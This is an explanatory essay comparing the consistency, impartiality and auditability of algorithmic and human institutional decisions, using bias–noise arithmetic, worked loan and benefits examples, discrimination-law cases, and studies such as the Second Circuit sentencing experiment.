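# Can AI Decisions Be More Impartial and Easier to Audit Than Those of Human Institutions?

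## What is claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, wholly or in part. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) lists university admissions, pre-trial detention, employee screening and immigration among the fields where this happens. Often software takes only the routine share of the work. At the Kansas Department of Labor, software now decides some cases on its own, and staff concentrate on those that need human judgment, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026).

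Much of the debate about such systems concerns the harm they can do, especially discrimination. But some scholars and AI developers also claim that decisions by software could be more impartial than those of officials and judges, and easier to check. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes that the law is meant to be impartial but depends on biased humans to interpret it, and that AI is the first technology that can make "broad, fuzzy judgements" mechanically and get the same result each time. He adds that a mature science of AI might let people look inside a finished model for hidden biases, which nobody can do with a judge. He does not propose replacing judges, and he calls these ideas "somewhat vague".

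### One application, decided twice

A man might apply for a state-paid carer after a stroke. If a caseworker reads his file and refuses the application, and a model given the same file then refuses it too, what could an outsider, such as the man's lawyer, find out about each refusal?

The caseworker has to put her reasons in a letter, and the lawyer can question her at a hearing. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) points out that people often do not know why they chose as they did, so her answers may be wrong even if she is honest. No one can hand her the same file with a different surname to see whether she still refuses, because she would remember the man. The lawyer could look for a pattern in several hundred of her past decisions, but no two of those files will be alike.

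With the model, the lawyer could submit the file again with the surname changed, and then a thousand more times with other changes. This kind of test is the main attraction of the idea, but it is possible only if the agency has kept the version of the model that made the decision and lets the lawyer use it. The lawyer would also have nobody to question at the hearing. If the refusal came with written reasons, the lawyer would still need to find out whether those reasons had anything to do with the result.

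The hopeful claim is really four claims, and each can be true or false on its own:

1. The model treats like cases alike (consistency).
2. It ignores what should not matter (impartiality).
3. Outsiders can find out how it decides (auditability).
4. When someone finds a fault, someone can correct it (correction).

It is easy to find cases where one of these properties holds and another fails. A lottery for scarce flats ignores applicants' surnames but treats identical applicants differently. A legislature can publish a benefits formula in a statute, while the agency that applies it may have no power to correct it. A company may correct its model every week and never let outsiders examine it. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. Even if the coach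 does this with perfect consistency, the choice is baseless. People call a decision "arbitrary" either because the decision-maker is inconsistent or because there is no good reason for the criterion, a point the chapter takes from the scholars Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman. Software is a fairly direct remedy for inconsistency but does much less about bad criteria.

### Three kinds of software

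How far the four claims hold depends on what sort of software makes the decision.

Coded rules are software that applies decision criteria that people wrote out, such as a benefits formula. An outsider can read the criteria and check whether the program follows them. This check matters because programmers make mistakes and may set policy themselves where the written policy is vague.

A trained predictor is a statistical model that learns from past cases to score new ones, for example by their risk of fraud. Its developers choose an objective, which is the outcome the model is built to predict or maximise. The objective may be a past human decision, such as the mark a teacher gave an essay, or a later event, such as the grades that students earn at college. Auditors therefore need to inspect the training data, the objective and the scores. The objective deserves particular suspicion because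 institutions tend to settle for one that they have data on. For example, a police force that wants to predict crime has records of arrests, which depend on whom its officers chose to arrest.

A useful measure of such a system is its wrongful flag rate, the share of people with nothing wrong in their case whom it marks for investigation. If 950 out of 1,000 claims are in order and a fraud score marks 95 of those 950, the rate is 10%. An agency that investigates only the marked claims cannot calculate the rate exactly, because it never learns how many of the others were in order.

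A language model is a general-purpose model that reads a case file as text and writes a decision or a draft. Nobody wrote out its criteria for awarding a carer, and its developer did not train it for that purpose. An outsider can usually see only the text that goes in and the text that comes out. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco studied models this way in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, which examines how 26 language models judge what is legally reasonable. They put 25 questions to each model 20 times and analysed the numbers that came back. This can reveal a good deal about how a model behaves, but it gives a different kind of knowledge from reading a formula. Someone who calls algorithms "transparent" may therefore be right about the formula but wrong about the language model.

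### Rules, standards and discretion

The kind of law matters as well. A rule, such as a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, fixes the answer in advance, while a standard leaves it to judgment. Patel and colleagues give the example of a grocery store with a spill on the floor. The store has to take reasonable care, which depends on the circumstances, rather than meet a fixed deadline such as mopping it up within three minutes. Benefits law tends to mix the two. A limit on savings is a rule, and "unable to live safely at home" is a standard.

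Coded rules can apply the savings limit but do very little with the standard. This is why language models have revived the hopeful claim, and why Amodei stresses fuzzy judgments. But repeating a fuzzy judgment mechanically carries its own risk. Patel and colleagues found that the models occasionally treated a variable standard as a fixed rule.

Discretion is an official's authority to depart from the usual outcome because of the facts of a case. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes what can happen without it. An automated system for allocating state-provided caregivers had a field for foot problems, and a visiting assessor recorded that one applicant had none, because the applicant was an amputee. The entry was accurate but useless for deciding how much help the person needed, and the form had no place to record the amputation. Formalism means deciding by the letter of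 the legal rule, whatever one thinks of the result. The amputee's case illustrates that a person filling in a form can be as formalist as a program.

### Bias, noise and impartiality

Bias is error that leans in one direction, for instance against one group. Noise is unwanted variation between decisions on similar cases. Variation in judgments is sometimes harmless or even desirable, as the business scholar Olivier Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly. It is unwanted when two doctors give the same patient different diagnoses, since at least one of them must be wrong.

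A process can be perfectly consistent and still biased. Suppose the man with the stroke does qualify for care, and the right amount is 20 hours a week. Five caseworkers read his file separately and award 14, 18, 20, 22 and 26 hours. Their average is 20, so as a group they have no bias, but the care he gets depends heavily on which caseworker reads his file. A model reads the file five times and awards 14 hours every time, so it has no noise but a bias of six hours too few.

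Statisticians put the two kinds of error into one formula:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Here noise is the standard deviation of the decisions around their own average. The caseworkers score 0 + 16 = 16 and the model scores 36 + 0 = 36, so on this measure the inconsistent humans do better. Had the model awarded 17 hours each time, it would have scored 9 and beaten them, although every one of its awards would still have been too low. (The formula counts an hour too many as exactly as bad as an hour too few. An applicant might not agree.)

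In real cases there is often no agreed figure of 20 hours to measure against. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book, compares this to looking at the targets on a shooting range from behind. You can see how tightly each team's shots cluster, but not where the bull's-eye was. You can therefore measure noise without knowing the right answer, but you usually cannot measure bias that way. An auditor who saw only the two sets of awards would pass the model and worry about the caseworkers.

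The applicant is worse placed than the auditor to detect noise. Noise is statistical, and nobody can identify it in a single judgment, as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman explained in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. An applicant who sees only his own decision letter can't tell that the next caseworker would have given him twelve more hours.

Patel and colleagues found that language models' answers can be uniform and still lean in one direction. The models gave much more uniform answers than the people surveyed, and their answers were more favourable to the government and to corporations. The standard in that comparison is what ordinary people consider reasonable, but legal scholars dispute whether reasonableness depends on what people in fact think or do, or on what they ought to do. The lean is therefore a difference from lay opinion, and whether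 it is also an error depends on how that dispute is resolved.

Impartiality means deciding without regard to features of the person or of the decision-maker that should not matter. *Testing discrimination in practice*, another chapter of the fairness textbook, illustrates the influence of the decision-maker with a study by Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan of juvenile courts in Louisiana. In the week after the state university's football team lost a game it was expected to win, judges imposed sentences that were 7% longer on average. The whole effect came from judges who had studied at that university. A model has no loyalty to a team, so automated decisions avoid this source of partiality. The effect was also greater for Black defendants, however, and a model can acquire that sort of partiality from its training data.

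The usual check for it is the matched-pair test, in which a tester submits two cases identical except for one feature and compares the decisions. This avoids part of the bull's-eye problem, because the tester doesn't need to know the right decision, only that the changed feature should have made no difference. Researchers used the method on people long before they used it on software. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious CVs that differed only in the name, and the White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than the Black-sounding ones.

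A matched-pair test can miss a proxy, which is a permitted input that carries information about a forbidden one. For example, a postcode can indicate ethnicity. If the tester changes the name but not the postcode, a system that relies on postcodes will give both files the same answer. *Testing discrimination in practice* therefore warns against treating a passed test as proof of fairness.

Auditability is the degree to which an outsider can find out how decisions are made and whether they meet a stated standard. A tax office is highly auditable if it publishes its selection criteria and lets a university run test files through its software. It would be much less auditable if it kept the same software but answered every enquiry by citing trade secrets, so auditability depends partly on how the office behaves. Someone must also state the standard before an audit, because access to the system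 does not provide one.

### An old hope, and the older safeguards

People wanted impartial decisions long before computers existed. The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) described an ideal type, or deliberately pure model, of bureaucracy in a work published after his death. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) summarises its core as a hierarchical, professional, rule-bound and impersonal body of public servants. In his chapter on bureaucracy, reprinted in *The Anthropology of the State*, Weber writes that such officials work by calculable rules and "without regard for persons". He thought bureaucracy came closer to perfection the more completely it kept love, hatred and everything else incalculable out of official business. He also discussed the picture of the judge as an automaton that takes in documents and fees at the top and delivers a verdict with reasons at the bottom.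 He noted that people angrily rejected this picture, perhaps because a thoroughly bureaucratic justice would come rather close to it.

Nobody has to trust Weber's officials on their character alone. They keep written files, a higher office supervises them and hears appeals against their decisions, and each act has, in principle, a reason that others can debate. Modern institutions add further checks. Courts follow precedent, so a litigant can point to an earlier case and ask why this one should be decided differently. Inspectors review samples of files, and published statistics let outsiders compare offices. None of these checks requires knowing what an official was thinking. They work less well than they should, partly because, as Weber wrote, bureaucracies always tend to exclude the public and hide what they know from criticism.

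### Four positions

Kleinberg and colleagues hold that outsiders can examine an algorithm's data, objective and outputs in ways they cannot examine a person, provided that the law requires the algorithm's owners to keep records and make them available. Kahneman and colleagues are the best-known proponents of the argument that people who ought to agree decide similar cases very differently, so any fair comparison must count the inconsistency of the officials whom software would assist or replace.

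*When is automated decision making legitimate?* is among the works that take a third position, that the institution must answer for a decision by giving reasons and letting people challenge and correct the result. On this view, automation can weaken those protections even when the model is accurate. Holders of the remaining position accept that software may follow rules faithfully but object to the consequences, because a system that applies inherited rules or copies past decisions also carries forward any faults in them. Weber noticed a version of this problem among human officials. He wrote that formal equality before the law does little for people without property, who want justice and administration to even out their chances in life.

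## The view that algorithms can be examined in ways people cannot

Computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, and legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue mainly that discrimination should become easier to prove once an algorithm takes part in a decision, as long as the law makes the algorithm's owners keep the right records. They focus on screening decisions, in which someone selects people from a pool by predicting how each will turn out, as employers, lenders and colleges do. The algorithms they discuss are trained to make these predictions. Language models fit the argument less well, because an agency that uses one rarely has the training data or a single objective to inspect.

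### Why it is hard to prove that a person discriminated

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a requirement, such as a running test for security guards, that looks neutral but disadvantages one group more than others. An employer who uses such a requirement has to show that the job calls for it.

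Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary real estate company that has hired few women. A rejected applicant sues. Like most of the women who applied, she has more years of schooling than the men who got the jobs. The company replies that it cares more about work experience, and the men have more of that. Her lawyers suspect that the company thought of this reason afterwards, but the company never used a written formula. Its managers formed a general impression of who would be the "best worker", and none of them admits to anything when the lawyers question them.

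The managers may be lying, but they may also not know their own reasons. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help a stranger when others are present. When they asked their subjects, directly and tactfully, whether the other people had influenced them, the subjects kept saying no. In another experiment, Ellen Langer and her co-workers had someone with five pages to copy ask to jump the queue at a photocopier. When the person gave no reason, 60% of people agreed. That rose to 94% when the person claimed to be in a rush, and to 93% when the person said "because I have to make copies", which is no reason at all.

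These experiments concern queues and bystanders, and a manager who spent an afternoon on a shortlist might understand her own reasons better. When the request was to copy 20 pages, the empty reason no longer persuaded people, so they do pay attention when more is at stake. But hiring can be quick too. Kleinberg and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which hiring managers looked at each CV for six seconds on average.

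Statistics only partly fill the gap. Studies using fictitious CVs can show that employers as a group favour white-sounding names, but not that any particular employer did. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer cited figures showing that death sentences were more common when the defendant was Black and the victim white. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge because he had no proof of discrimination in his own case. Examining a single employer closely yields too few cases. If a firm has hired ten people in five years and might have weighed twenty qualifications, nobody will find two applicants who differed only in sex.

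### The trainer and the screener

If the real estate company had used an algorithm, an outsider could examine how people built it and experiment with it. Kleinberg and colleagues base their case on these two options. They concede that nobody can work out what an algorithm will do by reading its code, and that one has to run it. They call this a mathematical impossibility, which is true of programs in general, although people can still work out what a short benefits formula will do by reading it.

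They point out that there are really two algorithms. The *screener* takes the characteristics of one applicant and returns a score. The *trainer* produces the screener from records of past cases. People who worry about what "the algorithm" might be doing usually picture the screener, as if it had a logic of its own. But the screener is the mechanical product of the trainer, and people had to make several decisions to set the trainer up:

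1. They collected records of past cases.
2. They chose an objective, such as sales in an employee's first year.
3. They chose which facts about each person to supply as inputs.
4. They ran a procedure that searches for the combination of inputs that best predicts the objective.
5. They tested the result on cases that they had kept out of the training.

People have the least control over the search in the fourth step. If left-handed police officers have performed as well as right-handed ones, the search will give handedness no weight, without any programmer having to decide that. A dishonest programmer could still insert a penalty for women by hand or deliberately do the training badly. An auditor with the same data, inputs and objective can check for this by training her own version. If hers predicts the objective much better than the firm's, the firm needs to explain why.

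When a company uses an algorithm to choose among candidates, a plaintiff's lawyers no longer depend on a manager's account of why he preferred someone. The company must specify an objective to train the model, and the lawyers can demand to know what it was. If it was first-year sales, an expert might find that predicting sales over two years would have removed the disadvantage to women with almost no loss in total sales. The company would then struggle to defend its choice. Lawyers can also compare a company's explanation with its own records. If a company says it selected for punctuality because it values punctuality above everything, it will look foolish if its performance reviews never mention it.

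Any of these choices can unintentionally put a group at a disadvantage. A data-entry firm might measure output in hours at the desk, which counts against people with more to do at home. A more common mistake is to use a past human judgment as the objective. A model that predicts whom the managers would have hired will reproduce the managers' preferences. Sometimes no objective is suitable. Mullainathan (2019), in the talk *Discrimination by Algorithm and People*, called parole a terrible use for such algorithms, because the risk of reoffending is only a small part of what a parole board has to consider.

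Inputs cause problems when they contain more information about one group than another. A firm might look up the rankings of four-year colleges, which white students attend at higher rates, but not those of two-year colleges. It can also collect too little information. If it records where applicants went to high school but not how well they did there, an excellent student from a poor school looks the same as everyone else from that school.

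A less obvious flaw in the training records is that they cover only the people whom someone accepted. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a manager who feels threatened by competent women and hires only women who interview badly. A model trained on data about his staff will underrate women. Selection can also distort the records in the opposite direction. In *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) consider judges who release Black defendants before trial only when the risk is especially low. The released Black defendants are then safer than the released white defendants, and a model trained on those records would learn this difference. An auditor therefore cannot assume that prejudiced people produce data biased in the same direction, and has to find out how the earlier selection worked.

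### Dividing a gap between groups

Kleinberg and colleagues use these distinctions to split a gap between two groups into parts. For any way of scoring applicants, write Δ for the average score of the advantaged group minus the average score of the disadvantaged group. They then compare four ways of scoring the same people:

- *f* is how well each person would truly perform.
- *g* is the outcome that the designers chose to measure instead.
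- *h* is the prediction of *g* that the designers are aiming for, using only the inputs they have.
- *t* is the score that the trained screener actually gives, which estimates *h* from a limited set of past cases.

The gap in the actual scores is then

Δ(t) = Δ(f) + [Δ(g) − Δ(f)] + [Δ(h) − Δ(g)] + [Δ(t) − Δ(h)]

Everything on the right cancels except Δ(t), so the equation is true whatever the numbers are. It is useful because the first piece is the real difference between the groups, and the other three come from the objective, the inputs and the training, in that order. A piece can be negative, so a poorly chosen objective may hide a real difference as well as exaggerate one.

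A difference counts as "real" here if it arose outside this decision. For example, if women can repay less because other employers underpaid them, that is a real difference in the equation. Kleinberg and colleagues call it structural disadvantage and accept that society may want to do something about it. Rambachan and colleagues, who include three of the same four scholars, divide a gap slightly differently, into differences in base rates, in measurement error and in estimation error. Work on the algorithm can reduce only the last two. Reducing differences in base rates requires earlier policy changes, such as better schools.

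### A gap of twelve points

Suppose a city can afford 1,120 home repair loans, and 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply. The city trains a model on its past borrowers to predict who will never pay late, and gives it each applicant's job record for the last two years. The model ranks the applicants, and the city approves the top 1,120, of whom 620 are men and 500 are women. The approval rates are 62% for men and 50% for women, a gap of 12 points. The city has kept everything, and a court gives an expert access to it.

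The expert changes one component at a time and keeps each change. After each one, she retrains the model and ranks the same 2,000 people again. First she adds borrowers from neighbouring cities, because this city had lent to few women. Then she adds job records going back ten years, so that a break to look after a baby no longer looks like chronic unemployment. Finally she changes the objective from never paying late to repaying in full.

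| Change | Men approved | Women approved | Gap (points) | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 620 | 500 | 12 | |
| More training records | 610 | 510 | 10 | 2 |
| Longer job records | 605 | 515 | 9 | 1 |
| New objective | 575 | 545 | 3 | 6 |

By this count, the training accounts for 2 points, the inputs for 1 and the objective for 6, and 3 points remain. But if she had changed the objective before the job records, the new objective might have cut the gap from 10 points to 6, and the longer records from 6 to 3. She would have ended with the same model, yet the objective would account for 4 points instead of 6, and the inputs for 3 instead of 1. The order matters because a long job record helps little in predicting who will pay on the exact day but a good deal in predicting who will repay in the end, so the longer records help more once the objective has changed.

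The order could matter a lot in court. If the city chose the objective and a contractor supplied the job records, each would prefer the order that puts more of the blame on the other. Kleinberg and colleagues' equation uses one fixed order, which the table follows in reverse, but there is no mathematical reason to prefer that order. The expert could report both results and add that, with the training records already improved, the objective and the inputs together account for 7 points in either order.

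The equation divides average scores, but applicants care about approvals, which also depend on the cut-off. If the city could afford only 300 loans, the same scores might produce a different gap in approvals and a different division of it. The last 3 points are also a real difference only if the three repairs were complete, since they include the effect of any flaw the expert overlooked. She can't check this directly, because nobody knows whether the people the city refused in earlier years would have repaid. Kleinberg and colleagues describe this as a critically important problem that researchers have done little to investigate systematically.

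The expert can, however, estimate what the changes would cost. If the revised ranking would lead to 1% more in unpaid loans, the court can ask whether avoiding that loss justifies approving 45 fewer women. Kleinberg and colleagues regard this as one of the main benefits of using an algorithm. Decision-makers can see the figures, though they still have to decide how much money a fairer result is worth.

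### What a matched pair adds

The division explains a gap across 2,000 people, and a matched-pair test can then examine the decision about one of them. The expert takes the file of a woman who scored 68 when the cut-off was 70, and changes the entry for sex. The score is still 68, because the city never gave the model that entry. The expert then changes it back and reduces the woman's time out of work from ten months to none, and the score rises to 74. The woman's lawyer now knows that she would have got the loan without the break from work, which no loan officer could have told him for certain.

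The city has passed the test for sex and still has a gap of 12 points, most of which it could have avoided. This is why Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, object to relying on such tests. Researchers who study discrimination usually try to estimate the effect of race or another protected characteristic on the decision, so they miss unfairness in decisions that are formally blind to that characteristic. Jung and colleagues propose instead measuring "unjustified" disparities, in which decisions favour one group over similarly qualified members of another. For the city, that would mean comparing men and women who were equally likely to repay.

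A model can also fail a matched-pair test even though it is fairer than the one it replaced. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a firm whose managers rate salesmen sensibly but give every saleswoman the lowest mark. A model without information about sex has to treat all the ratings alike. A model with that information can use the men's ratings and ignore the women's. An auditor who submitted the same file once as a man's and once as a woman's would then get different scores, so the improved model would fail the test.

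They tried the idea on records of 4,274 white and 469 Black American students, simulating a college that works down separate ranked lists of Black and white applicants. They held the share of admitted students who went on to get low grades at 14%. Black students made up 7% of the admitted class when the model had no information about race, and 19% when it did. The result comes from a simulation with fairly few Black students, and the authors expect that courts would be very uncomfortable with a model that uses race. Still, it shows that ignoring a characteristic does not guarantee accurate judgments of people.

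### Repairing software and repairing people

In the newspaper column *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) compares his work on the CV study with Black- and white-sounding names to his work on a later study that found racial bias in a widely used health-care algorithm. The CV study resembled a covert operation and took months. He and Marianne Bertrand invented many applicants, collected job advertisements every day, faxed the CVs, set up telephone numbers with voicemail and waited for employers to call. Studying the algorithm was routine statistical work, equivalent to checking its decision about a patient hundreds of thousands of times.

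Mullainathan found that the repairs differed even more. The CV study had not shown that any one firm was at fault, and training people to overcome unconscious bias seems to have a modest effect at best. For the algorithm, he and his colleagues and the manufacturer each built a prototype that would correct the bias the researchers had found. He concludes that software is easier to update than the "wetware" in our brains.

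This is convincing as a claim about the effort involved. But someone still has to want the update and pay for it, as the manufacturer in his example was willing to do. Kleinberg and colleagues themselves describe public agencies that cannot build such systems and buy them from firms, which can then charge high prices for updates. An agency that can't afford the updates keeps using a model trained on conditions that no longer exist. The researchers John Logan Koepke and David Robinson call the outputs of such a model "zombie predictions".

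### What the law would have to require

Kleinberg and colleagues say repeatedly that none of these benefits comes automatically. The owner of an algorithm has to store the training data, the objective, the inputs, the training procedure and the screener, and open them to examination and experiment. If the expert in the loan case had only the screener, she could run matched pairs but could not retrain the model to divide the gap. A description of the objective alone would let her criticise it, but not show what a different one would have done.

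The method also requires a system that does not change. Owners of search engines and online advertising systems constantly retrain them on new data, and may keep no copy of the version that was running at a given moment. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that legislators could require such copies, though compliance might be expensive. They cite the Dodd-Frank Act as a precedent. The United States passed it after the 2008 financial crisis, and it required firms to record every transaction in a swaps market worth $400 trillion.

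Without such rules, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect. The lawyers for the woman who sued the real estate company could at least question the managers and look for a colleague who had overheard something. If a contractor had scored her application and refused to disclose the model as a trade secret, the lawyers would have had nobody to question and nothing to test. The case for algorithms therefore depends on comparing well-regulated ones with human decision-makers as they are today.

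Sunstein and the same three co-authors (2020) repeated a year later in the journal PNAS that algorithms make discrimination easier to detect only with "the right changes to legal and regulatory systems". They wrote that the way people use algorithms today can increase the risk of discrimination. Mullainathan wrote in his column that the United States lacked the necessary regulation, and called for a well-funded agency with highly trained auditors. In his talk, he said that researchers very rarely get to study a working algorithm from the inside.

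Disclosure may also affect how strict other rules should be. In a theoretical model by Rambachan and colleagues, a regulator who cares about equity can ban firms from using certain characteristics. If firms must disclose all their training data and training procedure, the regulator does best to let them use any characteristic that helps predict the outcome. A ban on using race or sex might then be partly a substitute for being able to examine the algorithm.

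### An early objection to audits, and a reply

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argued in *Accountable Algorithms* that audits and disclosure are often not enough to hold software to account. One of their reasons is the number of possible cases. An application form with only 30 yes-or-no questions can be filled in more than a billion ways, and a tester who has tried a million of them can't be certain about the rest, even those that differ only slightly from the ones tested. No general method can remove this uncertainty, because Rice's theorem shows that, for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no procedure can determine for every possible program whether the program has it.

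They also point out that testing a system from the outside reveals little about why it gives a particular answer. If two similar files get different answers, a programmer may have written a special exception, the files may fall on either side of a sensible boundary, or the system may be oversensitive to small changes.

These points are strong objections to any promise of a guarantee. They are weaker objections to Kleinberg and colleagues' argument, because a discrimination case does not require proof about every conceivable applicant. The expert in the loan case can run all 2,000 real files, and Kroll and colleagues accept that testing can work well for particular programs, especially those designed with testing in mind. The difficulty about causes is a reason to demand access to the trainer, as Kleinberg and colleagues do.

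Kroll and colleagues raise another worry that exposes a gap in the later proposal, which is that storing a model does not prove that it made the decision. An agency might disclose a fair rule after using a different one, and anyone with access to the computer's records can rewrite them. The remedies they propose include a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Before any applications arrive, the agency publishes a short code calculated from its program. The code reveals nothing about the rules, but the agency could not later pass off a different program as the original, because the code would not match. This would suit a tax authority, which has good reason to hide what triggers an investigation. With a commitment, an agency can show that it fixed its rules in advance and, using other techniques as well, that it applied them to everyone. As Kroll and colleagues acknowledge,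 it cannot show in this way that the rules were good.

Kroll and colleagues' legal objection concerns correcting an algorithm after an audit finds bias. The city of New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, and minority candidates passed at about half the rate of white candidates. Fearing a disparate-impact lawsuit, the city discarded the results. Some of the successful candidates sued, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled for them. It held that an employer who takes such a step because of race needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. Kroll and colleagues inferred that an agency that corrects a biased algorithm after the fact might face the same problem, and that it is safer to design against discrimination from the start.

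In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), a reply to an article in the University of Pennsylvania Law Review, law professor Pauline Kim grants that an audit cannot show exactly how or why discrimination occurred. But she argues that good design cannot prevent it either, because many of the causes lie outside the code. For example, supervisors may have rated women unfairly low, or harassment may have made it harder for women to do their jobs well. Even a flawless program will reproduce the effects of both in its predictions, and people will find out only by looking at the results.

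Kim also thinks that Kroll and colleagues misread the *Ricci* case. New Haven had announced the format of the examination and given candidates three months to study. Frank Ricci, who is dyslexic, had paid someone to record the study materials for him. The city then took the results away from identifiable people who had relied on its promise. An employer who audits a hiring algorithm and revises it for future applicants breaks no such promise, because no applicant can reasonably expect the criteria never to change. Kim cites a 2013 case in which a federal appeals court rejected a white Buffalo police officer's claim. He had come top in the old promotion examination, and the city had replaced it with a new one, perhaps partly to get more racially balanced results.

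As the law stood in 2017, Kim had the stronger case. The Supreme Court had said in *Ricci* itself that employers may consider fairness to all races when designing a test, and lower courts had let employers replace old tests with new ones. The cases she cites concern employment, but she expects the principles to apply more widely. If they do, the city in the loan example could retrain its model for next year's applicants. Withdrawing loans from men it had already approved would look much more like what New Haven did. The woman who scored 68 would benefit only if she applied again or won a claim of her own.

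## The view that human decisions are the less consistent alternative

An agency that rejects a model must still have people decide its cases, so several scholars argue that the model should be compared with the officials the agency actually employs. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, point out that those officials have limited memories, get tired and can be racially prejudiced, and that groups of them succumb to groupthink. They want agencies to choose case by case whether to use an algorithm, after checking that the task suits machine learning and that software would demonstrably improve on current practice. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, extends the comparison to judges. He argues that if software ever writes better briefs than human lawyers, the same technology could produce judges that people should accept as no less reliable than human ones.

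The strength of this argument depends on how well officials do now. Much of the evidence concerns noise, and Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) collected it in *Noise* from fields as different as child protection and forensic science. They recommend a noise audit, in which an organisation gives the same realistic case to several employees who do interchangeable work, asks each for a precise figure and compares the answers. When they asked 828 chief executives and senior managers how much expert judgments of this kind would differ, the most common answer was 10%. Their audit of insurance underwriters found a median difference of 55%, according to the economist Arnold Kling's review of the book for Econlib.

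Sunstein said on a University of Chicago podcast that inconsistent human decisions are unfair, because the result depends on which official a person happens to get, and harmful, because the mistakes add up rather than cancel out.

### Why a biased model can make smaller errors

The formula that splits average squared error into bias² and noise² takes one line of algebra. Hai-Jew (2023), in *Book review*, quotes the starting point from *Noise*: the error in any single judgment is the bias plus a leftover "noisy error". Call them *b* and *e*. The squared error is then

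(b + e)² = b² + 2be + e²

When we average this over all the judgments, the middle term disappears, because *b* is the average error and the deviations from it cancel out. This leaves b² plus the average of e², which is noise². The result holds for any set of judgments, whoever or whatever made them, so an office gains as much from removing noise as from removing the same amount of bias.

Suppose three officers at an insurance fund each estimate how many weeks three injured workers will be off work, and a model does the same.

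| | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual weeks | 10 | 20 | 30 | | |
| Officer A | 11 | 15 | 25 | −3 | 17 |
| Officer B | 8 | 24 | 28 | 0 | 8 |
| Officer C | 11 | 21 | 37 | +3 | 17 |
| Model | 13 | 23 | 33 | +3 | 9 |

As a group, the officers have no bias, because their three estimates for each worker average out to the correct number. The model's estimate is always three weeks too high, but its average squared error is 9, while the officers' is 14. Officer B's own estimates are slightly better than the model's, but workers can't choose their officer.

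The officers' 14 has two components. Officer A tends to guess low and Officer C tends to guess high. Kahneman and his co-authors call this level noise, and it contributes (9 + 0 + 9) / 3 = 6. The other 8 is pattern noise, the differences in how the officers react to particular workers that remain after allowing for their general tendencies. Kling notes that, according to the book, pattern noise is the largest source of noise in many systems. There is also occasion noise, when the same person would decide the same file differently on another day, as the Louisiana judges did after a football defeat.

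A manager could bring the officers' score down to 8, better than the model's, by telling A to add three weeks and C to subtract three. She could also eliminate the model's errors by subtracting three weeks from each of its answers. Both corrections require records of how long people were actually off work.

The example is favorable to the model in one respect, because the model's error is the same for every worker. Another model might answer 15, 15 and 30 every time. Its average error would be zero, but its average squared error would be 16.7, worse than the officers'. Noise in the book's sense means different answers to the same file, so a model without noise can still be wrong by different amounts about different people. An auditor therefore has to work out the bias file by file.

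Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, writes that algorithms eliminate noise and can reduce bias, though they may also perpetuate discrimination. The claim about noise is true of coded rules and of trained predictors that nobody retrains. It is less certain for language models, which can give different answers to the same question, so researchers have to measure how much their answers vary.

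### Fifty judges and the same files

The most direct way to detect noise in a court is to give many judges identical files. In 1974 the federal trial judges of the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, ran this test on themselves. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) describes how 50 judges received five reports on convicted defendants each week for six weeks and wrote down the sentence they would impose in each case. The first 20 reports came from the files of local probation offices, with names and dates changed, and represented the courts' ordinary cases.

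In the first case, the sentences ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. The other sentences also varied widely. Of the 45 that the researchers could rank, twelve were for 15 years or more, and twelve were for 8 years and a $20,000 fine or less. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison.

Almost all the judges were relatively severe in some cases and relatively mild in others, a kind of variation now called pattern noise. A defence lawyer therefore could not have solved the problem by learning which judges to avoid. Judges with long service on the federal bench disagreed as much as newer judges did.

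The judges worked from written reports and never met the defendants. The sentences they stated were also longer than the time a prisoner would serve. The range in the first case shrinks to between one year and six years and eight months if it is measured by when the defendant could first apply for parole. Partridge and Eldridge nevertheless considered the disagreement a reasonably good approximation of what happened in the circuit's courtrooms, except in one district where judges discussed sentences with each other beforehand. A strength of their study is that it gave judges full reports. In *Sentence Decisionmaking*, Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) surveyed 264 federal judges across the country but described each of 16 invented offenders by only seven facts, and they accepted that some of the disagreement might have disappeared if the judges had known more.

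Marvin Frankel, the judge who chaired the group that organised the 1974 experiment, campaigned for sentencing guidelines, and Congress provided for them in 1984. Anderson, Kling and Stith compared judges with similar caseloads before and after the guidelines. The expected difference between two typical judges' average sentences fell from about 17% (4.9 months) to about 11% (3.9 months). The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005. According to Kahneman in Behavioral Scientist, noise in sentencing then returned to roughly its old level and the judges were happier.

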